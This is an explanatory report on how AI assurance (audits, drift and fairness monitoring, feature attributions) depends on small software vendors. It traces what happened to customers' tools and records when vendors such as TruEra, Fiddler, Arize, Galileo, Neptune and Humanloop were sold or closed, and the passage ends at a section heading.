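# How AI assurance depends on small software vendors, and what happens when they are sold or close

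## What AI assurance is and which tools it relies on

AI assurance means measuring and checking an AI system and giving others evidence they can use to trust or challenge it. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against agreed benchmarks, and communicating them inside and outside the organisation. Much of the measuring relies on software, which organisations often rent from small, young companies instead of writing themselves.

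A lender might use a model to decide whether to accept or refuse loan applications. The model, trained on several years of past loans, uses an applicant's income, debts and missed payments to estimate the chance that the applicant will repay. The lender accepts applicants whose estimated chance is at least 60% and refuses the rest. A refused applicant may want to know why, and a regulator may want to know whether the model turns down women more often than men.

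### The basic terms

An audit is an evaluation against set criteria by someone who then reports the findings to the organisation being audited, the public, a regulator or a court. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) gives roughly this definition and sorts auditors by their tie to the organisation. A first-party auditor works for the organisation, a second-party auditor works under contract to it, and a third-party auditor has no contract with it. A bias audit looks for unfair bias in a model's inputs and outputs, while a compliance audit checks the organisation against its own policies and the law.

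Audits are occasional, but monitoring is continuous. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to mean recording a model's behaviour and responding to it, so that performance does not decline unnoticed. A monitoring tool, which vendors also call an "AI observability" tool, records the model's inputs and outputs and raises an alert when a measure crosses a limit. Often the tool measures drift, a change in inputs or outputs compared with a reference period. Suppose 30% of the lender's applicants used to have low incomes, 50% middle and 20% high, and the shares are now 50%, 35% and 15%. Credit-risk teams commonly summarise such a shift with the population stability index. For each income band, they subtract the old share from the new, multiply the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and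 then add up the results. Here the index is about 0.17, which would trigger an alert if the limit were 0.1 but not if it were 0.2. Drift does not prove that the model has gone wrong. It may still judge poorer applicants well, and the lender will find out whether it does only as their loans fall due.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) uses "fairness testing" to mean assessing whether a system produces systematically different outcomes for different social groups, and looking for the sources of bias. A fairness metric measures the difference. If the lender accepts 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from US employment law. Another metric compares acceptance rates only among applicants who would have repaid. It can give a different result, and the lender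 will struggle to compute it because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Reid Blackman, chief executive of the audit company Virtue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that "you can't be fair according to all metrics at the same time", so somebody has to decide which metric suits the case.

In AI assurance, an explanation usually means a feature attribution, a method that gives each input a share of the responsibility for one output. Suppose a model's average estimate is 80%, its estimate for a particular applicant is 50%, and only debt and missed payments matter. With only the applicant's debt taken into account, the estimate would be 65%; with only the missed payments, it would be 70%. Debt therefore lowers the estimate by 15 points if it is considered first and 20 if it is considered second, an average of 17.5. Missed payments lower it by 10 or 15 points, an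 average of 12.5, and the two averages add up to the 30-point difference. These averages are called Shapley values, an idea from game theory, and the free software library SHAP estimates them for models with many inputs. They describe the model's arithmetic, so paying off the debt would not necessarily raise the applicant's estimate by 17.5 points. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often misinterpret or distrust such analyses.

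### One refused application, step by step

Suppose the lender rents its monitoring tool as a hosted service, which means the vendor's servers run the software and store the lender's records. This example illustrates a common arrangement, but products differ.

On 3 March the model scores an applicant at 50% and the lender refuses the loan. A short piece of vendor code, which the lender's engineers have built into the loan system, copies the inputs, the score, the decision and the model's version number to the vendor's database, where they are stored with all the other decisions. At the end of the month the vendor's software compares March's applications with those from the reference period, the first half of the previous year, and gets the 0.17 given above. This exceeds the lender's chosen limit of 0.1, so the tool emails the credit-risk team. An analyst opens the dashboard, traces the shift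 to an advertising campaign that brought in younger applicants, checks that early repayments look normal, and closes the alert with a note. When an auditor asks in October how the lender monitored the model during the spring, the lender exports a report from the tool that includes the figure, the alert and the analyst's note.

| Step | Code | Data | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Vendor wrote it; it runs in the lender's system | Lender, until the copy leaves | Lender chooses which fields to send |
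| Storage | Vendor | Vendor, though the lender has its own loan file | Vendor holds the retention period |
| Comparison | Vendor | Vendor | Lender chooses the reference period and bands; vendor stores them |
| Alert | Vendor | Vendor, with an email at the lender | Lender chooses the limit; vendor stores it |
| Human review | Vendor's dashboard | Notes with the vendor, the lender or both | Lender's own procedure |
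| Report | Vendor | Lender has the exported file; vendor has the records behind it | Vendor's template, lender's choice of dates |

Records of the human part of assurance are the most easily scattered. One participant in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of how people and AI can share audit work, is a compliance lead who tracks findings through tickets, quarterly reports and an outside company's governance platform. Anyone reconstructing a decision later would need all three.

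With self-hosted software, the lender runs the program on machines it controls and holds the database and settings itself. The vendor only writes and updates the code, but the lender may be unable to read it. *PASTA* (2026), a paper on automated compliance checks, reports that commercial governance platforms typically keep their implementations confidential.

If the vendor switches the service off, the lender's checks stop that day, and it may also lose the evidence of earlier checks. The model keeps deciding loans, but nobody gets an alert. The evidence survives if the lender has exported it. The lender can restart the checks with another tool, or for a while with a spreadsheet. If it kept the model's inputs and scores in its own files, it can also go back and examine the weeks when no checks ran.

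If the stored records are deleted, the lender might have a new tool running within days and still be unable to show the October auditor that an alert went out in March, what limit applied, or why the analyst let it pass. An exported report helps, but an auditor who has only the report cannot check the 0.17, because recomputing it requires the applications and the reference data. Without the settings, the lender cannot resume the same check, and old alerts become hard to interpret.

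### Software vendors and audit firms

A company that supplies a monitoring tool and a firm that audits a lender both sell "AI assurance", but they do different jobs. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's technology ministry, separates technical tools for assessing systems from advice, training and help with procedures. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) notes that second-party auditors include specialists and the "big four" accountancy and consulting firms.

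Audit firms can work with very little of the software that vendors sell. A survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues describes two recruitment cases. In one, outside researchers under contract to the screening company pymetrics examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. In the other, the audit firm ORCAA assessed a competitor, HireVue, through documents and interviews. If a firm like ORCAA closed, its client would still have last year's report but would need a new auditor for next year. The firm's working papers might be lost, but the client would keep its own daily record of what its model did, unless the firm also ran the tool that kept that record. The survey lists one such company, Parity, among its ready-made audit tools and Parity's chief executive among its second-party auditors.

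Many of these suppliers are small. DSIT estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance goods and services in the UK in 2024. Of these, 84 specialised in AI assurance, up from 17 in a 2023 government study, and most of the specialists were micro, small or medium-sized. The 84 include advisers, so fewer than 84 sell tools. Third-party assurers of all kinds remain a fairly small part of the market, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The roadmap uses "third-party" more loosely than the audit literature does and includes firms that the client pays.

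### Which tools exist and who uses them

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) describe the field in detail up to 2023. Between August 2022 and September 2023, they gathered 390 tools, first from audit studies, news articles and existing lists, and then by searching Google and the code-sharing site GitHub. They also held 27 interviews, 22 in North America and five in Europe, with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They count checklists and statements of principles as tools, as well as programs.

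Most of the tools help with setting standards (184 in the paper's text, 194 in its summary table) or analysing a model's performance (116 or 126). The researchers found only 43 or 45 tools for discovering harms, 13 or 14 for campaigning over the results and two for communicating them. Their interviewees likewise said they could measure things but had trouble getting data about the systems, applying consistent standards and making anyone act on what they found.

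Of the 390 tools, 77.9% were freely available and open-source, but this is weaker reassurance than it seems for a lender worried about its vendor. Ojewale and colleagues counted only publicly listed tools, which they acknowledge raised this share. Close to half of the catalogue is standards material, only 8% of which includes any code or data, and a free checklist cannot monitor a loan model. Proprietary tools made up 30.1% of performance-analysis tools, the category that includes monitoring, and 42.4% of explanation tools.

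The paper's appendix describes the companies behind the tools, using figures from the funding database Crunchbase where it had them. Big companies built a disproportionate share of the most popular performance-analysis tools. OpenAI had raised about $11.3 billion and the data company Databricks about $3.5 billion. The specialists in monitoring and explanation were far smaller: Arthur had raised $60.3 million, Fiddler AI $45.2 million and TruEra $42.3 million, and none of the three had more than 100 employees. Weights & Biases, whose software tracks machine-learning experiments, had raised $250 million and had between 251 and 500 employees. Some of these specialists have since been sold.

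GitHub activity gives a different ranking. The most copied repositories were Scrapy and Selenium, general programs for collecting web pages and automating browsers. SHAP came fifth, with 2,993 copies ("forks") and about 20,000 bookmarks ("stars"). AI Fairness 360, a fairness toolkit that began at IBM, had 715 forks and 2,116 stars. These counts measure interest but are a poor guide to whether anyone will fix future faults, and several interviewees were uneasy about how poorly existing tools were maintained. Many auditors preferred to build their own, partly because the ready-made ones did not fit their needs. One internal auditor also preferred this because controlling the test infrastructure gave their verdict weight inside the organisation.

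The earlier survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues suggests the same, but its sample was small. Only 56 of its 152 respondents had ever taken part in an audit. Just 7% said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. On a separate question, 38% said they used no ready-made tools such as AI Fairness 360, from which Ojewale and colleagues derive that 62% used existing tools. The survey does not state how many people answered these two questions. Between 43 and 46 auditors answered neighbouring questions, and if a similar number answered these, 7% is three people. Auditors also kept most of their work private. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. With so little published, clients, auditors and vendors may hold the only copies.

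In a newer review, Kuehnert and colleagues collected 226 tools from the research literature. They found that the makers of only 82 had published any evidence of testing them for usability or effectiveness, even when a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. About a quarter of those 82 dealt with monitoring. The review sorted tools by user and stage of development, so it does not replace the 2023 figures on makers and licences.

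Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and those who did often improvised after a public incident. From 2023 on, more of them describe established in-house procedures and wider use of toolkits, and some have documentation duties that count towards their performance targets. The participants came mostly from the United States, Britain and Europe, and most of the evidence comes from interviews, so the review is better evidence of a shift towards routine testing than of how many firms have made it. It suggests that losing a tool would now disrupt routine work in places that had no such routine a few years earlier.

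## How the tool vendors have been bought and what happened to their products

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues recorded the finances of Arthur, Fiddler AI and TruEra, three small vendors of monitoring and explanation tools. TruEra sold its technology in 2024, and Fiddler agreed to a sale in November 2026. TruEra's buyer wanted tools for checking language-model applications as well as older kinds of model. Fiddler's buyer was mainly interested in AI agents, as were the companies that bought two other vendors, Galileo and Arize, earlier in 2026. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a document, then emailing a customer. A monitoring tool for agents records each step and grades the result, often using a second language model.

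The lender's credit model is a conventional model, which takes a fixed set of inputs, usually one row of a table, and returns a score. Drift measures, fairness metrics and feature attributions suit such models. When the lender's vendor is sold, the lender needs to know whether the new owner will keep those functions, and whether the lender can still use them without buying the owner's other products.

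### Sales and closures since 2024

The table covers vendors of software for testing, monitoring or governing AI systems whose sale or closure became public between January 2024 and early December 2026. The cases come from the trade press and company announcements, which tend to cover large deals and familiar names, so a start-up that closed quietly would probably be missing. The table also leaves out every vendor that is still independent, so it cannot show what share of vendors were sold or closed. Calculating that would require a list of all the vendors trading in January 2024 and a record of what became of each.

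| Announced | Vendor | Buyer | Price | Kind of deal | Product afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | TruEra | Snowflake | Not announced | Purchase of chosen technology; Snowflake hired key staff | Snowflake planned new features inside its own platform |
| 2025 | WhyLabs | Apple | Not announced | Company purchase | Hosted service closed; code became open source |
| 2025 | Humanloop | Anthropic | Not announced | Anthropic hired the team | Service closed |
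| 2025 | FairNow | AuditBoard | Not announced | Company purchase | AI governance joined AuditBoard's compliance software |
| 2025 | Neptune | OpenAI | Not announced | Company purchase | Hosted service closed |
| 2026 | Langfuse | ClickHouse | Not announced | Company purchase | Open-source tool with a new owner |
| 2026 | Traceloop | ServiceNow | Not announced | Company purchase | Open-source tool with a new owner |
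| 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI | Not announced | Company purchase | Testing tool with an AI developer as owner |
| 2026 | Helicone | Mintlify | Not announced | Company purchase | Open-source tool with a new owner |
| April 2026 | Galileo | Cisco | Not announced | Company purchase, now complete | Became Splunk Agent Observability |
| August 2026 | Arize | Dynatrace | $915 million | Company purchase, now complete | Dynatrace is adding it to its own platform |
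| November 2026 | Fiddler | CrowdStrike | About $400 million, according to press reports | Agreement; still pending on 17 November | CrowdStrike plans to sell it as Falcon Observe |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | About $95 million, according to press reports | Agreement | CrowdStrike plans to add it to its Falcon platform |

Most of the buyers already sell a much larger product to the same customers. Snowflake stores and processes companies' data, Dynatrace and Cisco's Splunk business monitor their computer systems, and CrowdStrike protects those systems from attackers. TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* also includes Snowflake's purchase of Observe among these acquisitions, but Observe is not in the table because it monitored software in general.

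FairNow sold AI governance software, including bias testing. Its buyer, AuditBoard, makes software for audit, risk and compliance teams. Those teams have to produce fairness results, so AuditBoard has more commercial reason to keep the bias testing than a company that sells mainly to engineers or security staff.

### TruEra and Snowflake

TruEra's customers were companies concerned about credit models, and it thanked Standard Chartered, Union Bank, KBC and Zurich Insurance by name when it announced its sale in May 2024. Its software monitored conventional models, traced drops in performance to their causes and explained what the models did. More recently, it had added checks for language models, first in a free library called TruLens and then in a paid product.

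Snowflake wrote on its blog that it would acquire the "TruEra AI observability platform", but it told investors in its quarterly results that it intended to "acquire certain technology assets and hire key employees" (Snowflake, 2024).

The wording given to investors matters most to customers. In an asset purchase, the buyer takes the technology and staff it has chosen, and the old company keeps the rest, including any customer contracts the buyer has not agreed to take over. A bank whose contract stayed with TruEra could still have a legal claim on it, but TruEra's three founders and many of its engineers were moving to Snowflake, so TruEra might no longer have been able to do the work. In their announcements, neither company gave existing customers an end date for the old service or promised that it would continue.

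Snowflake bought TruEra for more than its language-model tools. In its announcement, it also mentioned finding the causes of faults in conventional models, detecting bias, and helping organisations show that they comply with AI regulations. But Snowflake promised these benefits to users of its own platform, at an unspecified later date, and did not commit to keeping any particular drift, fairness or explanation function. A bank that already kept its loan records in Snowflake could hope to use some of TruEra's methods again, but one that kept the records on its own servers would have had to copy them to Snowflake or look for another vendor.

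### Galileo and Cisco

Galileo, which started in 2021, sold tools for evaluating model outputs, blocking unwanted ones and monitoring systems in use. Cisco has bought Galileo, and Splunk now offers the product as Splunk Agent Observability. It includes all three functions, along with usage and cost tracking.

Splunk describes all of these functions in terms of agents. When the companies announced the deal, they said that such tools must detect bias as well as hallucinations, meaning answers that a language model has made up. A tool finds bias in an agent's written answers by judging the text, but to find bias in loan decisions it needs data on each applicant's group so that it can compare acceptance rates. Galileo was already concentrating on language models before Cisco bought it, so few lenders are likely to have lost a credit-model monitor in the sale.

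The acquisition is riskier for Galileo customers who do not use Splunk. Steve Koelpin, an engineer in charge of AI monitoring at a Fortune 50 company, told TechTarget that the acquisitions that work are "the ones that disappear into the platform", because every large company already has too many dashboards. That helps companies that run Splunk, but the more thoroughly Cisco integrates Galileo, the harder it could become to use without Splunk. Splunk's announcement does not cover whether customers can buy the tool separately.

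### Arize and Dynatrace

Dynatrace announced on 13 August 2026 that it would buy Arize for $915 million. According to *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026), about $815 million of this is cash, and the rest includes replacement share awards for Arize employees who move to Dynatrace. Both founders agreed to join Dynatrace, and one of them, Jason Lopatecki, was to keep leading the Arize team. *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reported on 2 October that the purchase was complete.

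These terms are better for continuity than TruEra's. Dynatrace bought all of Arize, including its contracts, and the share awards should give the engineers a reason to stay.

Arize's hosted product, Arize AX, still detected data drift in August 2026. It also tracked each step of an agent's work and measured how often a language model made things up. Whiting's description does not include fairness metrics or feature attribution, but it comes from a news story about agents, where they would be unlikely to come up. Dynatrace has owned the product for only two months, so a change in its functions would not yet mean much.

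TechTarget's *Dynatrace acquires Arize for AI agent development* describes a plan to link three products in a loop. Dynatrace would record what a system does, Arize would judge the quality of the language model's output, and Bluebox, a Dynatrace product that automates software development, would repair the agent. This loop would suit credit models poorly, because a lender that has to approve and document each version will not want a program to revise the model whenever a measure worsens. Lopatecki wrote that Arize "was built as an agent-first platform", but the company was founded in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so this describes the product Dynatrace wanted better than the one Arize's first customers bought.

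Dynatrace, which paid $915 million for Arize, has announced that it will add Arize to its own platform. It may also keep selling Arize AX to companies that use a competitor for everything else, and the price it paid gives it some reason to. Arize AX relies on OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, which are published formats for recording what software does. Customers that already use these formats can send their records to another vendor as well, which makes them less dependent on Dynatrace's plans.

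### Fiddler's move from explanation to security

Fiddler changed its business long before it found a buyer, as its funding announcements show. In 2019 it raised $10.2 million "to Make AI Explainable in Every Enterprise". In 2021 it raised $32 million as a specialist in explaining models and managing their performance, and it joined a research project with FinRegLab, which studies technology in financial services. In 2026 it raised another $30 million for "the Control Plane for AI Agents".

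Start-ups call such a change a pivot. A customer can lose a function in a pivot even though the vendor keeps its name and charges the same price. Arthur also moved toward language models. It began by monitoring conventional models, and in 2023 it released Shield, which filters a language model's inputs and outputs, and Bench, which compares language models.

At Fiddler the main casualty was fairness testing. Fiddler used to offer four ready-made fairness metrics for models that sort people into categories such as "accept" and "refuse":

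- Disparate impact is the ratio of acceptance rates that the four-fifths rule tests.
- Demographic parity compares the two acceptance rates directly.
- Equal opportunity compares acceptance rates among people who would have repaid.
- Group benefit divides the number of people the model accepts in a group by the number in that group who would in fact repay, and compares the groups.

The feature also examined overlapping groups, where comparing by race or sex alone can miss a disparity. Suppose equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women apply for loans, and a lender accepts all the black men and white women and refuses everyone else. Half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex get loans, so disparate impact is a perfect 1 by both race and sex, but it is 0 between black men and black women. Fiddler's software compared every pair of subgroups and displayed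 the lowest result.

Fiddler withdrew this feature in June 2024, but its release notes for that month do not mention the withdrawal. Cartacio (2024) reports it in the September entry of *Release Notes*, by which time Fiddler had also removed the documentation. Fiddler may have warned the affected customers directly, and there may not have been many, since at one stage it offered the feature only as a preview, on request. But a customer who relied on the June notes would have missed the change.

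By November 2026 Fiddler was again publishing a page about fairness, with the same four metrics and nearly the same explanations, but customers now have to build the metrics themselves. They can do this in Fiddler's software, which since November 2023 has let them write their own formulas, chart the results and set alerts on them.

Customers who write their own formula can get it wrong. The lender in the earlier example accepts 60% of men and 45% of women. Fiddler's old feature always divided the smaller rate by the larger, which gives 0.75 and triggers an alert set for values below 0.8. An analyst who writes the formula as the men's rate divided by the women's gets 1.33, which doesn't trigger the alert, and nothing on the dashboard would look wrong.

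Fiddler's explanation features lasted longer. In July 2026 it still documented feature attributions for conventional models, including two ways of estimating Shapley values and several simpler methods. An older page, *Point Explainability*, also listed explanations of a whole model and explanations within the monitoring screen, neither of which the 2026 page mentions. Fiddler seems to have moved at least some of this to its charts and model pages, which displayed each input's overall influence by August 2024. Drift monitoring apparently survived too. Fiddler's standard dashboards included data drift at the end of 2023, and none of its release notes up to September 2024 mentions removing it.

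Most of Fiddler's new work goes into language models. It started offering checks on them in October 2023, when it began to score text for toxicity, personal data and hallucination. Fiddler's *Changelog* (2026) highlights four changes in the release of 14 July 2026, and all four concern language models. A lender could still use Fiddler to monitor and explain a credit model that summer, but that part of the product was no longer the vendor's main interest.

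### CrowdStrike's plans for Fiddler

CrowdStrike announced in early November 2026 that it would buy both Fiddler and Dreadnode, a company that runs simulated attacks on AI systems to find their weaknesses. It did not disclose the prices, which the Wall Street Journal reported as $400 million and $95 million, according to Otto's *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (2026). The Fiddler purchase was still pending on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026). CrowdStrike expects to complete it by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to tell how the sale will affect Fiddler's product.

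CrowdStrike plans to offer the software as Falcon Observe, part of its Falcon security platform. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, called it "a flight recorder for every AI agent" in a speech quoted by Alspach (2026) in *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*. He gave the example of a regulator or a board asking what an agent did and why. Answering such questions is an assurance task, and Otto reports that Fiddler's records can be used in audits. So the sale could well improve the evidence companies hold about their agents.

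None of these accounts mentions credit models. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, describes Fiddler as a start-up that specialises in securing agents. Seven years earlier, Fiddler's stated aim was to explain AI in every enterprise.

Customers outside CrowdStrike's platform have some protection in the short term, because Fiddler's software can run in a customer's own environment. A lender that has installed it this way holds its own records and can keep using its current version for as long as the licence allows, but it still depends on CrowdStrike for updates. When CrowdStrike bought Pangea, another AI security start-up, it said it would integrate the technology into Falcon. If it does the same with Fiddler, a lender that uses a competitor's security software may eventually have to choose between adopting Falcon and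 running a version of Fiddler that is no longer updated.

### Why small vendors sell

Venture funding limits how long a company can stay independent. A venture fund typically has about ten years to return money to its own investors, so the companies it backs have to find a buyer or list their shares on a stock exchange. A modest, profitable business that monitored credit models for a few dozen banks might suit the banks well but be of little use to the fund. TruEra and Galileo each sold about five years after starting, and Arize after six. Fiddler had raised roughly $75 million, counting the 2026 round and the total that Ojewale and colleagues found, and its reported sale price is more than five times that.

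Regulation has been an uncertain source of income. Fiddler has told customers on its fairness pages, both before the withdrawal and in 2026, that disparate impact is "the only legal metric available" and that US law has not yet adopted the other three. If that is right, a company that wants a fairness tool only to satisfy the law needs a single ratio, which an analyst can calculate in a spreadsheet. It is hard to build a fast-growing business on selling that ratio. But this is one vendor's reading of US law, and none of the four sellers gave weak demand as its reason for selling, though few sellers would.

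There is better evidence that customers want fewer suppliers. In late 2025, the research firm Omdia surveyed 400 IT professionals and application developers about monitoring AI. TechTarget reports that 49% rated it important to monitor AI on the same platform as their other software. Only core functions such as accuracy, drift, response time and cost scored higher, at 53%, a difference of about 16 people. This suggests that respondents still want drift monitoring, but many of them would like to get it from a company they already pay.

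The survey is limited as evidence about assurance because its respondents were engineers and IT staff, who have good reason to dislike an extra dashboard. Compliance officers and auditors might have given higher priority to fairness tests or long-term records. Omdia also belongs to the company that publishes TechTarget, though that is no particular reason to doubt the figures.

Engineers' preferences matter because engineers often control the budget. At Koelpin's company, the team that monitors IT systems has also taken charge of monitoring AI. Varun Raj, who runs cloud and AI platforms at a consulting firm, told TechTarget that security teams get involved where there is a clear risk and governance teams set policy, but that "no single function fully owns it end-to-end". A small vendor therefore has to win over several departments with separate budgets, while Dynatrace or CrowdStrike can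 add the same function to a contract that one department has already signed.

CrowdStrike's results suggest that the approach is working. In the quarter it reported on 23 November 2026, its annual recurring revenue grew by $419.2 million, 58% more than it grew a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes this to customers moving more of their security onto its Falcon platform.

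### Whether a large buyer keeps a product alive

There is a good case for welcoming these sales. A start-up can run out of money, and a monitoring tool whose maker has gone bankrupt is worse than one with an indifferent owner. CrowdStrike takes in $1.58 billion a quarter, and earns as much revenue in five days as Fiddler ever raised from investors. It can afford support staff, security updates and long contracts. A bank may also be more willing to sign with a listed company than with one that has 100 employees.

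In three of the four deals, the buyer has used its greater wealth to support the product it acquired, or plans to. Galileo's tool is sold under Splunk's name, Dynatrace is adding Arize's product to its own platform and planned to keep a founder in charge of the team, and CrowdStrike plans to include Fiddler's technology in its main product. In the fourth deal, Snowflake's wealth did not help TruEra's customers because Snowflake did not take on the product. Snowflake had revenue of $828.7 million in the quarter it had just reported, far more money than TruEra had, but it spent that money on technology and people for its own platform and made no public commitment to TruEra's existing customers.

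A large buyer also has competing priorities. On 23 November, less than three weeks after the Fiddler announcement, CrowdStrike agreed to buy the security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. Fiddler's reported price is under 1% of that. 24/7 Wall St. lists the difficulty of integrating Zscaler among CrowdStrike's risks. While CrowdStrike's managers work on that, they are unlikely to give much attention to the fairness formulas of a few lenders.

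Independent vendors can drop functions too, so it would be unfair to judge a new owner against one that keeps them all forever. Fiddler was still independent when it shifted its focus to agents and when it withdrew its fairness metrics, more than two years before CrowdStrike made an offer. If it had stayed independent, it would have faced the same customers and investors. For a lender with a conventional model, Fiddler's change of market may already have done more damage than its change of owner will.

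## What happens when a hosted service closes

Unlike Fiddler's customers, who lost only some functions, customers of Neptune and Humanloop lost the whole service and any records they had not copied in time. Anthropic hired Humanloop's three founders and several of its staff in August 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune that December. OpenAI planned to keep Neptune's tools for its own use and wind down everyone else's access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025). Humanloop called its deal an acquisition, but *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025) reports that Anthropic did not take over Humanloop's assets or intellectual property, so the product had no new owner. Both buyers develop AI models, which raises a question about the independence of testing, but the customers' more immediate problem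 was copying their records before the services closed.

### What the two services held

Neptune was an experiment tracker, a tool that records what happens while a team trains a model. For each training run it stored the settings, the accuracy figures as they changed, text logs and any files the team uploaded, including models. Neptune claimed more than 60,000 users on its website, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI tooling provider Neptune to enhance its model training workflows* (2025). Verdict lists Samsung, HP and Roche among the companies that used Neptune.

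Humanloop stored prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, for companies that build applications on these models. It kept every earlier version of each prompt and a list of the versions in use. It also stored test questions, evaluation results and logs of each application's inputs and responses.

Some of this is assurance evidence. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026), a guide to running AI on supercomputers, recommends saving the validation curves, code version and dataset version of every run, because these make the chosen model auditable. A lender could use such records to show which loans its credit model was trained on and how well the model did in tests before approval. Humanloop's list of versions in use could show which instructions a customer-service chatbot was following on the day it gave bad advice. Unused prompt drafts and readings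 of processor load would be less useful to an auditor.

Researchers disagree about how much training records prove. *Position* (2026), a paper on checking machine-learning research, proposes that reviewers inspect experiment logs to confirm that real training runs produced the published numbers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that researchers choose what to log and which runs to share, and can alter a log before sharing it. This objection is stronger after a hosted service closes. While Neptune was running, an auditor could ask a customer to log in and open the original record. After Neptune deleted the original, the auditor had only the customer's copy and nothing to compare it with.

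### From the notice to the deletion

| Stage | Humanloop | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 17 July 2025, by email | 3 December 2025, in public |
| Payments | Billing stopped on 30 July | Renewals stopped on 3 December |
| Planned last day | 8 September 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
| Length of notice | 53 days | 92 days |
| Shutdown date given afterwards | None | 6 March 2026 |
| Stored data | Deleted, including backups | Deleted, with no recovery |

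Humanloop emailed its customers before it announced the closure publicly. BillinghamJ posted a copy of the email on the forum Hacker News in *Tell HN*. The email gave 8 September as the last day for the website and the programming interface, through which customers' own software connected to the service. Humanloop later wrote that it had tried to give as much notice as possible "whilst working through legal constraints". The notice on its website, Humanloop (2025), is dated 13 August, so a customer who missed the email and learned of the closure there had 26 days' notice.

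On the day of the deal, Neptune published its plans, closed sign-ups and trials, and promised refunds for unused prepaid service time (Neptune, 2025). Two days later, it moved the last day of service from 4 to 5 March. Until the service closed, Neptune would make only stability and security fixes, according to its *Press Kit*.

Both companies supplied a program for downloading the data. Humanloop's left out the logs and the individual judgements behind each evaluation unless the customer changed a setting. A customer who ran the program as supplied would have received a test's summary statistics but not the answers and verdicts that produced them. Customers with more than a million logs had to arrange a custom export.

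Neptune was still changing its export program during the notice period. In January it added advice on speeding up exports. On 11 February, 22 days before the planned shutdown, it documented how users of its older version could export the model registry, the catalogue of saved models and their versions. A team that had finished its export before Christmas could easily have missed this. Neptune also warned that the program skipped any run it had already copied, even if the run had since received new data. A customer that exported early and then added data to those runs therefore needed to export again into an empty folder.

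Neptune's warnings became more urgent as the shutdown approached. In a banner on its documentation, Neptune warned customers that exports "can take days to weeks", and in its export guide it added that heavy traffic near the deadline could slow or break them. The last version of its *Migration overview* told anyone who had not finished that they were "operating without a buffer". Any export still running at the shutdown would stop, and there would be no extensions. Neptune's support staff worked until 17:00 Central European Time, or 8:00 in California.

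Neptune planned to switch the service off at 18:00 UTC (10 am Pacific time) on 5 March. Its *Service shutdown overview* gives the actual time as 12:00 UTC on 6 March, 18 hours later, without explaining the difference. Neptune then permanently deleted everything it held for hosted customers: runs, models, metrics, logs, uploaded files, dashboards and reports. The export program copied settings, measurements and files but had no category for dashboards or reports, so customers who needed those as evidence had to save them some other way.

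Customers could not rely on the vendors' backups either. Humanloop promised by email to remove customer data from its servers and backups soon after the last day. Neptune told customers who asked afterwards that it could not restore anything.

Neptune promised to keep an archive of its documentation online, which customers may need in order to understand the files they exported. It also left its public code available to read but closed to changes. Other companies, however, have begun removing their software's connections to Neptune. PyTorch Lightning, a set of tools for training models, removed its built-in connection in *Lightning 2.6.4*. The developers would not normally remove anything in a minor update, but the connection would have been broken anyway. ZenML's *Neptune* warns that ZenML will soon remove its connection too. A team that wants to repeat an old training run with updated software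 may first have to edit the code that sent its results to Neptune.

### Why self-hosted customers had a deadline too

Self-hosted customers stored their own data, and according to Neptune's *FAQ*, their existing installations would keep working after OpenAI's purchase for as long as their licence keys were valid. But on 12 December Neptune added that on 8 March 2026 it would delete the repositories that held its installation files.

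Those files mattered even to customers who had already installed the software. Self-hosted Neptune runs on Kubernetes, a system that starts and restarts programs from packaged copies called container images. According to Neptune's guide to version 2.5, Kubernetes fetched these images from Neptune's online store by default, under a setting called "Always". This setting makes Kubernetes contact the store every time it starts a container, even if the machine already has a complete copy of the image.

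Suppose a bank restarts its servers on 9 March to install a security update. Kubernetes tries to contact a store that no longer exists, so Neptune may not start again. The bank still has all its records on its own disks, but not the program that displays them. To prevent this, the bank had to copy the images to its own store before 8 March and configure Kubernetes to use it, which is routine work for an engineer who knows about the deadline.

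Even then, the bank would have no support or security fixes, and its licence key might eventually expire. Neptune negotiated those terms with each self-hosted customer separately and did not publish them. WhyLabs' code became open source, so its customers did not need a licence key.

### How long an export takes

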